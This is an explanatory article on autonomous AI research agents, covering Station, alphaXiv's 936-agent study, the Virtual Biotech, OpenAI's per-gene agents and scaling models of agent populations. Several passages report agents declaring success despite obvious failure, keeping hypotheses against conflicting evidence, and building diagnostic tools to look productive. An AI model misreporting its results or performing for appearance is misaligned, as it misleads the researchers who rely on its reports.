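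Judging ideas in advance is difficult. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite research in which a language model's ideas seemed more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, the novelty advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished projects based on researchers' ideas. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025. A newer model may judge better, but it still has to choose an idea before anyone has tried it.

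Agents must also decide when to drop an idea. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a small Gemini model's failed attempts to find hidden laws in simulated experiments. In about a quarter of the failures they classified, the agent noticed that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. On problems about enzymes, the most common failure was exploring too few kinds of explanation. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also struggled in the shadow evaluations to decide which hypothesis deserved a week of computing, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

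### How Station works

Station is a simulated research community with no orchestrator. Its developers had previously tested it only on problems with a score, and Du and Chung adapted it for problems without one. A run lasts 300 rounds, called ticks. In each tick, every agent receives a message about its surroundings and replies once. Three of the six agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. They have no internet access, and nobody intervenes during the run.

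The agents move between rooms, and each room allows different actions:

- In the Research Center, an agent describes an experiment in ordinary language. Codex writes and runs the code and returns a report.
- In the Archive Room, agents publish papers for others to read and cite. A reviewer agent first assesses each paper by standards similar to those of a workshop at NeurIPS.
- The Mail Room is for private messages, the Public Memory Room is a forum, and the Common Room is a live chat.
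- In the Reflection Chamber, an agent can think about one topic over several turns without interruption.

A new agent works alone for its first 20 ticks, so it starts its research before it sees what the others think. It must leave after 150 ticks. Another agent running the same model replaces it and can inherit its name and private notes.

Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents from giving up on hard questions. One is the Supervisor, a GPT-5.5 agent that takes the role after publishing a paper and can then no longer run experiments or publish. Every other agent sends the Supervisor a proposal explaining why "a serious human researcher" would care about its topic, and the agent commits to that topic for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks on progress by mail, usually every ten ticks, and refuses almost all requests to switch early. Its instructions forbid it to suggest topics.

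The other mechanism is Meta Reflection. Every 50 ticks, each agent stops working, and GPT-5.5 replaces its usual model for three turns to review the agent's record in the role of an outside human expert. The prompt varies at random. With one version, GPT-5.5 checks whether the agent draws sweeping conclusions from a single failed run, and with another, whether it writes endless diagnostic tools to look productive.

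At the end, another agent running GPT-5.5 turns the record into a report of about 8,000 words. So although the six agents run on three models, much of the judgement about what matters comes from GPT-5.5. If it overrates a certain kind of question, the reflections could spread that preference to the whole group.

### Rediscovering three papers

To measure success without a score, Du and Chung used questions that people had already answered. They chose three papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The agents received each paper's main question and the materials to study it, but not the findings. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. A part counted as recovered only if the final report stated it and gave evidence.

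Station was compared with OpenAI's multi-agent mode, Codex Multiagent-v2, and with three versions of The AI Scientist v2, each running on one of Station's three models.

| | Station | Station after 100 ticks | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning in a game-playing program | 75.8% | 72.4% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Patterns in a language model's output | 70.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
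| Memory in small neural networks | 41.9% | 40.7% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average share of findings recovered | 62.7% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |
| Output tokens per run (millions) | 5.8–11.0 | 2.5–4.0 | 1.8–4.3 | 5.3–60.7 |

In the planning task, Station's agents investigated whether a program that had learned by trial and error to solve box-pushing puzzles forms plans internally. They almost always found signs of future moves in the program's internal state, but did less well at working out how it builds a plan or at changing the plan by altering that state. They missed that it plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets.

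The second task concerns a large table of a language model's outputs, with a row for each opening text and a column for each possible continuation. The original paper shows that a few patterns are enough to reconstruct most of the table, and that one can use them to predict the model's output for one text from its outputs for others. Station's agents found the patterns in every run but recovered only 18.5% of the findings about their uses.

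The third task shows the streetlight effect most clearly. The networks had to recall an input after a fixed delay, and the original paper explains how they store and forget information. Station's agents had to train the networks themselves, and often tried to improve the networks' memory, which they could measure, instead of explaining how it worked. The agents recovered 53.7% of the findings about the limits of memory, but only 7.4% of those about how the more complex networks forget.

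### Whether the comparison was fair

Du and Chung matched the systems by the total running time of their experiments. Each rival used at least as much time as Station averaged on the task, and some used far more. On the planning task, Station averaged about 44 hours of experiments, while one Codex run used 300.

The runs were not matched by number of tokens. Over a full run, Station wrote two to four times as many tokens as Codex, but after 100 ticks it had written about as many as Codex and had already recovered 61.2% of the findings. The AI Scientist v2 usually wrote more than Station, and several times as much on the memory task. So output tokens don't explain Station's lead. These figures exclude the tokens that agents read, which could add a good deal to Station's cost because its agents read one another's papers and mail.

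The instructions may explain part of the gap. Du and Chung adapted the Codex prompt from the one OpenAI used for the cycle double cover conjecture. Agents given this prompt must produce "a bounded empirical claim" and keep retesting their strongest conclusions until the required time is up. They may therefore verify a few findings very carefully, while the test gives higher scores to reports that cover many. Station's report writer, by contrast, is instructed to present its strongest findings confidently.

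GPT-5.5 graded all the reports. One of the planning paper's authors graded six of them without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgements, so the grading looks reliable. The list of findings is more debatable, because some items specify the method as well as the conclusion. For example, the list calls for changing the game-playing program's plan with a particular kind of signal, so an agent that showed the same thing another way could lose credit. Chung also co-wrote the planning paper, but the list was fixed before the runs, which limits how much this could have influenced the result.

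The agents might have learned some of the findings in training, since their models' knowledge ends between January 2025 and January 2026 and the planning paper came out in April 2025. But the rival systems recovered little using the same models, and the models also recovered little when Du and Chung asked them directly.

All of these systems are teams or run experiments in parallel, so the study compares ways of organising research and does not show that six agents beat one. Du and Chung also do not attribute Station's lead to its lack of an orchestrator, because Station differs from its rivals in its mix of models and in how its agents work.

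### What persistence adds

Removing both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection cut recovery on the planning task from 75.8% to 57.9%. The largest loss was in findings that required agents to build on earlier results. Average time on one line of research also fell, from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks, which is expected because the Supervisor forbids agents to leave a line early.

Even without the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, Station recovered three times as much as the best rival. The two mechanisms account for about a third of its lead on this task, and no experiment shows which other features account for the rest. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

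One case, though, shows how reflection helped. An agent had been studying how the game-playing program keeps track of walls and corridors, which has little to do with planning. During a reflection, the reviewer noticed this, and the agent applied the same method to the boxes, which the program has to plan around. After 71.7% of the 92 reflections, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their current line of research. That figure would be more informative if compared with the rate at other times.

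The gain from persistence also had a limit. The last 200 ticks of a run raised average recovery by only 1.5 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The agents may have spent that time on findings outside the original papers, in which case the value of the extra time depends on how good those findings were.

### What a specialist thought of the agents' questions

One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 18 of them (75%) a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused on small details that would reveal little about how the program plans.

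This is the most direct evidence of how well the agents judged what was worth pursuing, but it probably makes their judgement look worse than it was. It excludes proposals that led towards the published findings, which were presumably among the better ones. The ratings also come from one person, who had already decided how to approach the question. Another specialist might have liked more of the proposals.

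The rules for these proposals were meant to prevent this weakness by requiring each agent to argue that a human researcher would find its topic meaningful. But the Supervisor was instructed to approve most first proposals and then enforce them, so an agent with a dull topic had to stay with it for 60 ticks. The rules made agents more persistent but not much better at choosing topics.

### Two questions without a known answer

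Du and Chung also ran Station once on each of two questions with no paper to match. They then searched the reports by hand for promising findings and tested those themselves. These cases show what the agents can find, but not how often they find it.

One question was about subliminal learning. If a language model that prefers cats, for instance, writes sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers can pick up the preference, even though they contain nothing about cats. The agents used LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of values added to each layer of a model. LoRA's rank determines how many values it adds.

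The agents found that the preference transfers best at a medium rank and hardly at all at a high one. A human team, Nief and colleagues, had already reported the same pattern, but their paper appeared after the models' training data ended. The agents could not have read it, so they discovered the pattern independently.

The agents' fix for the failure at high rank does appear to be new. At rank 128, the second model named cats 4.4% of the time, no more than before training. When the agents trained only the first half of its layers, it named cats 30.2% of the time. Du and Chung repeated the test with five animals at two ranks, and training only the early layers worked better in all ten comparisons.

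The effect is real, but its importance is uncertain. Lawrence Feng later reported on the forum LessWrong that subliminal learning happens at every rank with enough data and a well-tuned training speed. The agents may have found a way around poorly chosen settings. People had also written a task description that suggested testing the settings and looking for the mechanism.

The other question was how to stop models that interpret images from describing things that are not there. The agents found that halving the output of one component in the last two layers, while the model reads its input, raised correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 other examples, the same change improved that model only from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points. The change helped all four models, but the gain for the one the agents had studied was much smaller than the first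 test suggested. A human team published a similar idea at about the same time.

### 936 agents on alphaXiv

The experiment on alphaXiv was much larger and less controlled. It ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 with 35 laboratories, some linked to Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich. The organisers' report appeared on 19 November and has not been peer reviewed, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report.

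The laboratories set the models, broad topics and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and wrote 936 studies, with code and data attached. All of the work was computational, and much of it was about language models. Times Higher Education reports that each agent typically led one study from start to finish while exchanging criticism and code with others. The experiment was therefore more like a collection of individual projects than the work of one large team.

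Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives their average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims that fit the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
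| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead on rigour is hard to trust because the judges rated the text of the papers, which can hide serious errors. Báo Mới reports that when reviewers in the same experiment followed up important criticisms by rerunning the code and checking the data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. Somebody had already raised a serious objection in each of these cases, so the result doesn't mean that half of all 936 studies were wrong.

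The novelty scores, by contrast, may understate the difference in novelty. They differ by only 0.4 points, yet the report found that 89% of human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Times Higher Education does not explain who made this classification or how. If it is roughly right, the AI judges' scores barely reflected a very large difference. Agents that use similar judgement to choose their questions would probably fail to detect it too.

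Without human direction, the agents drifted towards small, openly available models and minor variations on existing tests. These experiments need little computing power and give clear numerical results. Limited computing budgets probably contributed, since they ruled out studying large models. Agents also tended to cite work from their own group, which could keep a community on familiar topics even when it produces hundreds of papers.

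The agents were better at admitting mistakes than at finding original questions. They often corrected their claims in public before publishing, and in some groups they reported negative results as often as positive ones. They also found substantial errors in papers that people had published.

### How much of the choice was the agents' own

In all of these experiments, people limited which questions the agents could choose. Du and Chung supplied the main question, the trained models and the software. On alphaXiv, the laboratories chose the themes. Asaria and colleagues gave their ten thousand agents more freedom, setting only the goal of improving pretraining.

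When Fujimura reworded the brief statement of the research area during development, the topics of the agent's questions shifted a great deal. Fujimura eventually settled on applying a new technology to a problem in society, so a person had steered the agent toward questions of that kind.

Another uncertainty about alphaXiv is that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and nobody fully verified their reports. A laboratory might not think a brief comment such as "try a larger model" worth recording, even though it could change the whole study. Station is easier to assess because nobody intervened during its runs and Du and Chung released the agents' full dialogues.

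### Can present systems direct themselves?

Sceptics argue that current agents can carry out research but lack the judgement to direct it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts by agents to do machine-learning research, three of which failed. The recurring problems included a bias towards whatever was common in the training data, a tendency to declare success despite obvious failure, and a lack of scientific taste. If agents prefer familiar questions because of their training, adding more agents with similar training is unlikely to help.

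The alphaXiv organisers write that stronger models "will likely reduce many of the coding and execution errors", but that original questions and lasting conclusions still depend on people. If they are right, agents' papers will become more reliable, but the share with a new concept will stay low. The experiment is better evidence about present agents than about future ones, because it covers only 12 weeks and cannot show how novelty changes from one generation of models to the next.

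Others expect better environments to close much of the gap. Du and Chung point out that the same models recovered far more in Station than in other systems. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), whose contributors include the astrophysicist David Spergel, argues that well-designed teams of agents may become "AI scientists" that expand the capacity to form and verify hypotheses. It adds that scientific institutions would also have to change to verify the work and hold someone accountable for it.

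Yu and colleagues offer a more specific remedy, a program called EpiCompass that keeps a tree of the hypotheses an agent has considered. The program marks each experiment as supporting a hypothesis, conflicting with it, or neither. After each result, the agent revises how strongly it believes each hypothesis and notes what none of them explains. It then drafts four new hypotheses and picks one based on its novelty and fit with the evidence. The agent must review the whole tree before submitting an answer.

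With the same number of experiments, EpiCompass did better than three other methods on three sets of problems, with a relative gain in accuracy of up to 21% on the enzyme problems. This is good evidence that software can make agents take conflicting results more seriously. But each problem had a hidden law to find and a program to score the answer, so the agent never had to decide whether the law was worth finding.

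*Scientist World* (2026) proposes an environment that tests ideas by running experiments instead of judging how convincing they sound. It scores an agent by how much its method improves on the one human researchers had developed. This would expose many ideas that sound good but don't work. But it would also reintroduce a score, which would give agents a reason to choose questions where the score is easy to raise. A new explanation of how a network forgets, for example, might score low because it doesn't improve any method.

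So far, the evidence that better environments help is strongest where people have already chosen a good question. Station's agents pursued such questions much further than the rival systems did, but a specialist had a low opinion of most of the directions Station's agents added themselves. Optimists expect that changing the environment will improve those directions even with the same models, whereas sceptics expect the agents to work longer and make fewer mistakes, but on questions that are no better.

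An experiment could test this by running the same models in two environments. Several specialists would then rate every question the agents chose, without knowing which environment it came from. They would have to rate even the questions that match published work, which Du and Chung left out. Repeating the test with a newer model would show how much of any improvement comes from the model.

A person could tell the agents which questions look worthwhile. Du and Chung accept that such light guidance could narrow the gap, but object that relying on it limits how far autonomous research can grow. A specialist can read 24 proposals from six agents in perhaps an afternoon, but with thousands of agents, somebody would have to read proposals full time.

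## What happens when the number of agents reaches the thousands

In some of the largest groups of agents, people provide a single research question and a long list of items, such as clinical trials or genes, and each agent works on one item. Other groups have thousands of agents that exchange messages about one hard problem. Developers of either kind can truthfully say they used thousands of agents, even though the agents work very differently.

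### What an agent count means

A reported number of agents may count copies that each process one item, rather than agents working at the same time. The Virtual Biotech, a system from Stanford University, used 37,075 agents to read 37,075 clinical trials in about six hours, but they need not all have run at once. If each trial took five minutes, about 515 agents at a time could have finished the job in six hours by starting a new session for each trial.

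A count of agents may also refer to agents that run at the same time and talk to one another. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group sent an average of 270 messages each in 88 hours. According to Times Higher Education, the 936 agents on alphaXiv exchanged 9,500 messages in 12 weeks, or about ten each.

Developers can also count agents by adding up sessions over days or weeks. Carlini's 16 agents, for example, went through nearly 2,000 sessions while writing their C compiler. By that count, his team was as large as the one that OpenAI used to study mouse genes, described below.

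### One agent per clinical trial

*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents organised like a drug company. A chief scientific officer agent assigns analyses to specialists in fields such as genetics and clinical data, and combines their findings. According to the project's Stanford website, this agent first settles the scope of the question with the user. A reviewer agent checks the methods and claims and can call for more analysis. The 37,075 agents were copies of one specialist, the clinical trialist.

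The agents helped Zhang and colleagues study which properties of drug targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on, are associated with success in trials. The analysis covered 55,984 trials. For 37,075 of them, a trialist agent turned the trial's records into structured data about the outcome. A person who spent half an hour on each of these would need about ten years. Other analyses linked the drugs' targets to measurements of gene activity in single cells.

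Drugs did better if the gene for their target was active mainly in one type of cell. They were 40% more likely to move from Phase I, the first safety tests in people, to Phase II, and 48% more likely to reach the market. Their rate of adverse events was 32% lower. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* adds that targets did better if their genes worked more like an on-off switch than a dimmer. If one in ten drugs that enter trials normally reaches the market, a 48% increase would raise that to about one in seven.

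This is a pattern in past trials, so it doesn't show that choosing such a target makes a drug succeed. Companies may, for example, know more about these targets, which would help with everything from the dose to the choice of patients. The evidence is also weaker than the count of 55,984 trials suggests, because many trials test drugs against the same target. Adding agents can't solve either problem, or correct a mistake that every copy of the model makes, such as recording that a drug failed when the company stopped the trial for lack of money.

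The finding has precedents. *Tissue-specific genes as an underutilized resource in drug discovery* (2019) reports that genes active mainly in one tissue are rarer than expected among the targets of drugs in early trials, but more common than expected among the targets of marketed drugs. OncoDaily's *Single-cell RNA sequencing shows relevance for drug target selection* describes a study in which Emma Dann and colleagues used single-cell data and found that targets with high activity in the cell types relevant to a disease were more likely to progress. The Virtual Biotech's main additions are probably the size of its collection of trial outcomes and the link with adverse events.

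### A cancer strategy already in trials

The Virtual Biotech also assessed B7-H3, a protein associated with lung cancer. The agents found that the protein was abundant in fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) near tumours, and concluded that these cells seem to suppress the immune response there. They proposed an antibody–drug conjugate, which uses an antibody to deliver a toxic drug to cells that carry the protein.

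The agents used only information from before January 2025. According to Business Today, a pharmaceutical company independently developed the same broad strategy in August 2025, and its drug then received a "breakthrough therapy" designation from the US Food and Drug Administration. The Stanford team called this independent validation.

The dates don't support that description. The drug appears to be ifinatamab deruxtecan, from Daiichi Sankyo and Merck. Its August 2025 designation was based on a Phase 2 trial, with support from an earlier one, according to Merck's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan Granted Breakthrough Therapy Designation by U.S. FDA* (2025). The first trial in people had begun in 2019, according to *Immunological mechanisms and antibody-drug conjugates targeting B7-H3 and B7-H4 in ovarian cancer*. By November 2023, the review *Unlocking New Horizons in Small-Cell Lung Cancer Treatment*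 had reported that 11 of 21 patients with small-cell lung cancer responded to the drug. The designation suggests that the strategy is promising, but the agents did not predict it, because it was in the literature well before their cut-off date.

The agents' explanation involving fibroblasts may be newer. The antibody in ifinatamab deruxtecan does not bind to the mouse version of B7-H3, so the early mouse experiments could not show what the drug does to the tissue around a tumour. Testing the explanation would require human tissue or a different antibody.

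In a third study, the agents investigated why the drug vixarelimab had disappointing results in a trial for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. They suggested that other signals in the body can replace the one the drug blocks, and proposed a biological marker for choosing patients. Stanford presents the system's results as hypotheses that need further testing. When *Science* published the study in September 2026, the team was still planning laboratory tests of other targets the agents had identified.

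### One agent per gene

The following month, OpenAI worked with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research to apply the same division of work to data from mouse brains. It announced the project in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. The agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences.

The data came from an experiment in which scientists used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to disrupt 1,947 disease-linked genes and measured gene activity in about 7.7 million cells. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) puts the number of agents at nearly 2,000. Each agent took one disrupted gene, examined how the cells had responded, and searched the literature for an explanation. The researchers combined the agents' reports into a "reasoning atlas" that connects genes, cell changes,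 papers and possible mechanisms.

The analysis took 32 minutes. PerturbAI estimates that people working one gene at a time would need months to a year, but *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, notes that nobody ran a human team alongside the agents to test the estimate.

The agents reproduced some known results and suggested new leads. One concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Disrupting the gene raised the activity of genes that produce cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier research in which cells produced extra cholesterol when they failed to transport it properly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. Biologists could test whether a faulty DCTN1 gene changes where cholesterol goes in a neuron and whether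 that contributes to the disease.

Another lead concerns Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that work together to control cell growth. In some neurons of the cerebellum, disrupting Tsc2 changed the activity of many genes involved in communication between neurons, but disrupting Tsc1 did not have the same effect. This may help explain the brain abnormalities in tuberous sclerosis. But the data contain only about 4,000 cells per disrupted gene on average, spread across the whole brain, so this comparison could be based on a small number of cerebellar neurons. The editing may also have worked better on one gene than on the other.

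No laboratory experiment has confirmed the new leads, and the preprint has not been through peer review.

### Whether the thousands did better than one

OpenAI and its partners also compared the distributed agents with a single agent. IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) reports that biologists compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. They preferred the distributed agents' report in 75% of their reviews and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the rest ties. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the 20 pairs had split 15 to 3 with two ties, random preferences would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

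The reviewers considered novelty, supporting evidence, confidence and how much a finding deserved follow-up. Their judgments help researchers choose what to study next, but experts can prefer an explanation that turns out to be wrong.

On the largest workload, the distributed agents cited more than 700 papers and the single agent cited 11. The token budgets were almost certainly unequal, since finding and using 700 papers takes far more tokens than finding and using 11. The single agent also had to fit many genes into one context, while each distributed agent started with an empty context and one gene.

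A fairer comparison would be with a single agent that starts a new session for each gene. It could write the same reports, because the agents did not need one another's results. If every session took the full 32 minutes, all 1,947 would take about 43 days. The experiment is therefore good evidence that parallel sessions save time and that one overloaded context produces worse reports, but it gives little reason to think that 2,000 agents together can find out anything that one agent could not.

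### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies also run thousands of agents to develop new AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were working on its research at a time. These agents presumably do many separate jobs for many employees, so the figure is probably closer to the company's total number of agents than to the size of a team.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the entire increase, but the exact share depends on how the models defined "led".

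That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that, by OpenAI's measurements, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

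That figure leaves out the tasks that failed. If 70% of the tasks succeeded, for example, agents completed fewer than 35% of all tasks without help. In the closest independent test, Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, agents did all the engineering, but specialists rejected both papers.

### Two models of what more agents add

Ten thousand agents rarely do ten thousand times as much as one. One reason is that some steps have to wait for others. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. If s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, N agents finish a project faster than one agent by a factor of

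1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 5%, 10,000 agents finish about 20 times as fast as one (1/0.050095 = 19.96). Even a billion agents could not be more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential 5% would still take as long as before.

Agents may also duplicate one another's work. The economist Charles Jones described this problem for human researchers in 1995, with a model in which output grows in proportion to

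N^λ

where λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nobody duplicates anything. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 agents produce 100 times as much as one, and doubling the output takes four times as many agents.

| Agents | Speed-up, s = 5% | Speed-up, s = 25% | Output, λ = 0.5 | Output, λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.0 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 100 | 6.3 |

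A project can have both problems. If duplication makes 10,000 agents only as productive as 100, and 5% of the work is sequential, the project goes 16.8 times as fast as it would with one agent. Neither formula includes coordination overhead, which can make a larger team perform worse than a smaller one on the same budget.

But Amdahl's limit applies to a single project. Suppose 10,000 agents split into 100 groups of 100, each with its own project and no duplicated effort. Each project then goes 16.8 times as fast as it would with one agent, and the whole population produces about 1,680 times as much. A large population is therefore much better suited to many moderate projects than to one urgent one, but somebody has to supply 100 questions worth answering, and the agents on alphaXiv were not good at that.

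### Evidence for the two parameters

The sequential share is close to zero when agents read clinical trials, because no agent needs another's result before it can start. Only the combined analysis at the end has to wait. If waiting was the only reason that 20 agents in Cursor's first browser team did the work of about 2.5, the sequential share was about 37%. Reorganising the work let Cursor use hundreds of agents, so the share depends partly on how people divide it.

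In the study of research ideas that Asaria and colleagues cite, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct, which gives a rough estimate of duplication. If the number of distinct ideas follows Jones's formula, λ is about 0.64. But the next 4,000 ideas would probably include more repeats, so λ may fall as the number of agents grows. Good organisation can raise λ, as Carlini's new test did by giving his agents different bugs to fix.

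Economists have similar trouble measuring λ for human research. They can see that progress in a field has grown more slowly than the number of researchers, but this could be because researchers duplicate one another's work or because the remaining ideas are harder to find. A shared record of results could reduce duplication among agents, but it would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

The formula also suggests how much Anthropic's 26% might speed up its research. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the company's research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This estimate is rough because 26% of the work isn't necessarily 26% of the time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead.

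### When experiments run short

Waiting for experiments is the clearest case of a sequential step. PerturbAI took months to produce the mouse data that the agents analysed in 32 minutes. Suppose the experiment took four months and people would have needed another six to analyse the data. Cutting the analysis to half an hour would shorten the project from ten months to four, making it 2.5 times as fast. Testing the leads would then take more laboratory work. A laboratory that could test 50 leads a year would need 39 years to test one per gene.

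Computing power is usually the scarce resource in AI research. Suppose a company has 1,000 processors for experiments, each experiment occupies one processor for 30 minutes, and an agent needs ten minutes after each experiment to prepare the next. The processors can run at most 2,000 experiments an hour, and about 1,333 agents are enough to keep them busy. With 10,000 agents, the number of experiments stays the same, and each agent runs one every five hours. The extra agents may reduce the total, because running them also takes processors.

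Agents can make each experiment more useful by thinking more about it. They can check the code before a run, stop unpromising runs early and test ideas on smaller models. AutoScientists gives some support for this, because its team needed only about half as many experiments as the single agent to improve a small language model. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones.

It is still unclear how far thought can replace computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but their two models support opposite forecasts. In the first, researchers and computing power were good substitutes for each other. The second accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as the best models grow. In that model, researchers and computing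 power were complements, so extra researchers add little without extra computing power.

### Forecasts of millions of researchers

Several people expect far larger populations of agents than today's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the computing power he expected in 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) millions of copies of a model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI company runs 200,000 copies of an expert coding agent by March 2027.

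None of them expects progress to speed up in proportion to the number of agents. Aschenbrenner thought that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. If a leading company had 500 researchers before, 100 million would be 200,000 times as many, and a tenfold speed-up would correspond to a λ of about 0.2. Amodei also expected roughly a tenfold speed-up, in biology. The coding agents in *AI 2027* speed up progress in algorithms only fourfold, which would fit a sequential share of 25%. These forecasts already assume severe bottlenecks, so they depend less on the number of copies than on whether the agents can do the work.

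An optimist can also object that Amdahl's formula treats the sequential part as fixed. The copies in *AI 2027* work about 30 times as fast as a person, so any sequential step that consists of thinking would also take less time. If the whole 5% were thinking, the limit would rise from 20 to 600. But if half of it were waiting for cells to grow or a model to train, the limit would be just under 39, and even instant thinking would raise it only to 40.
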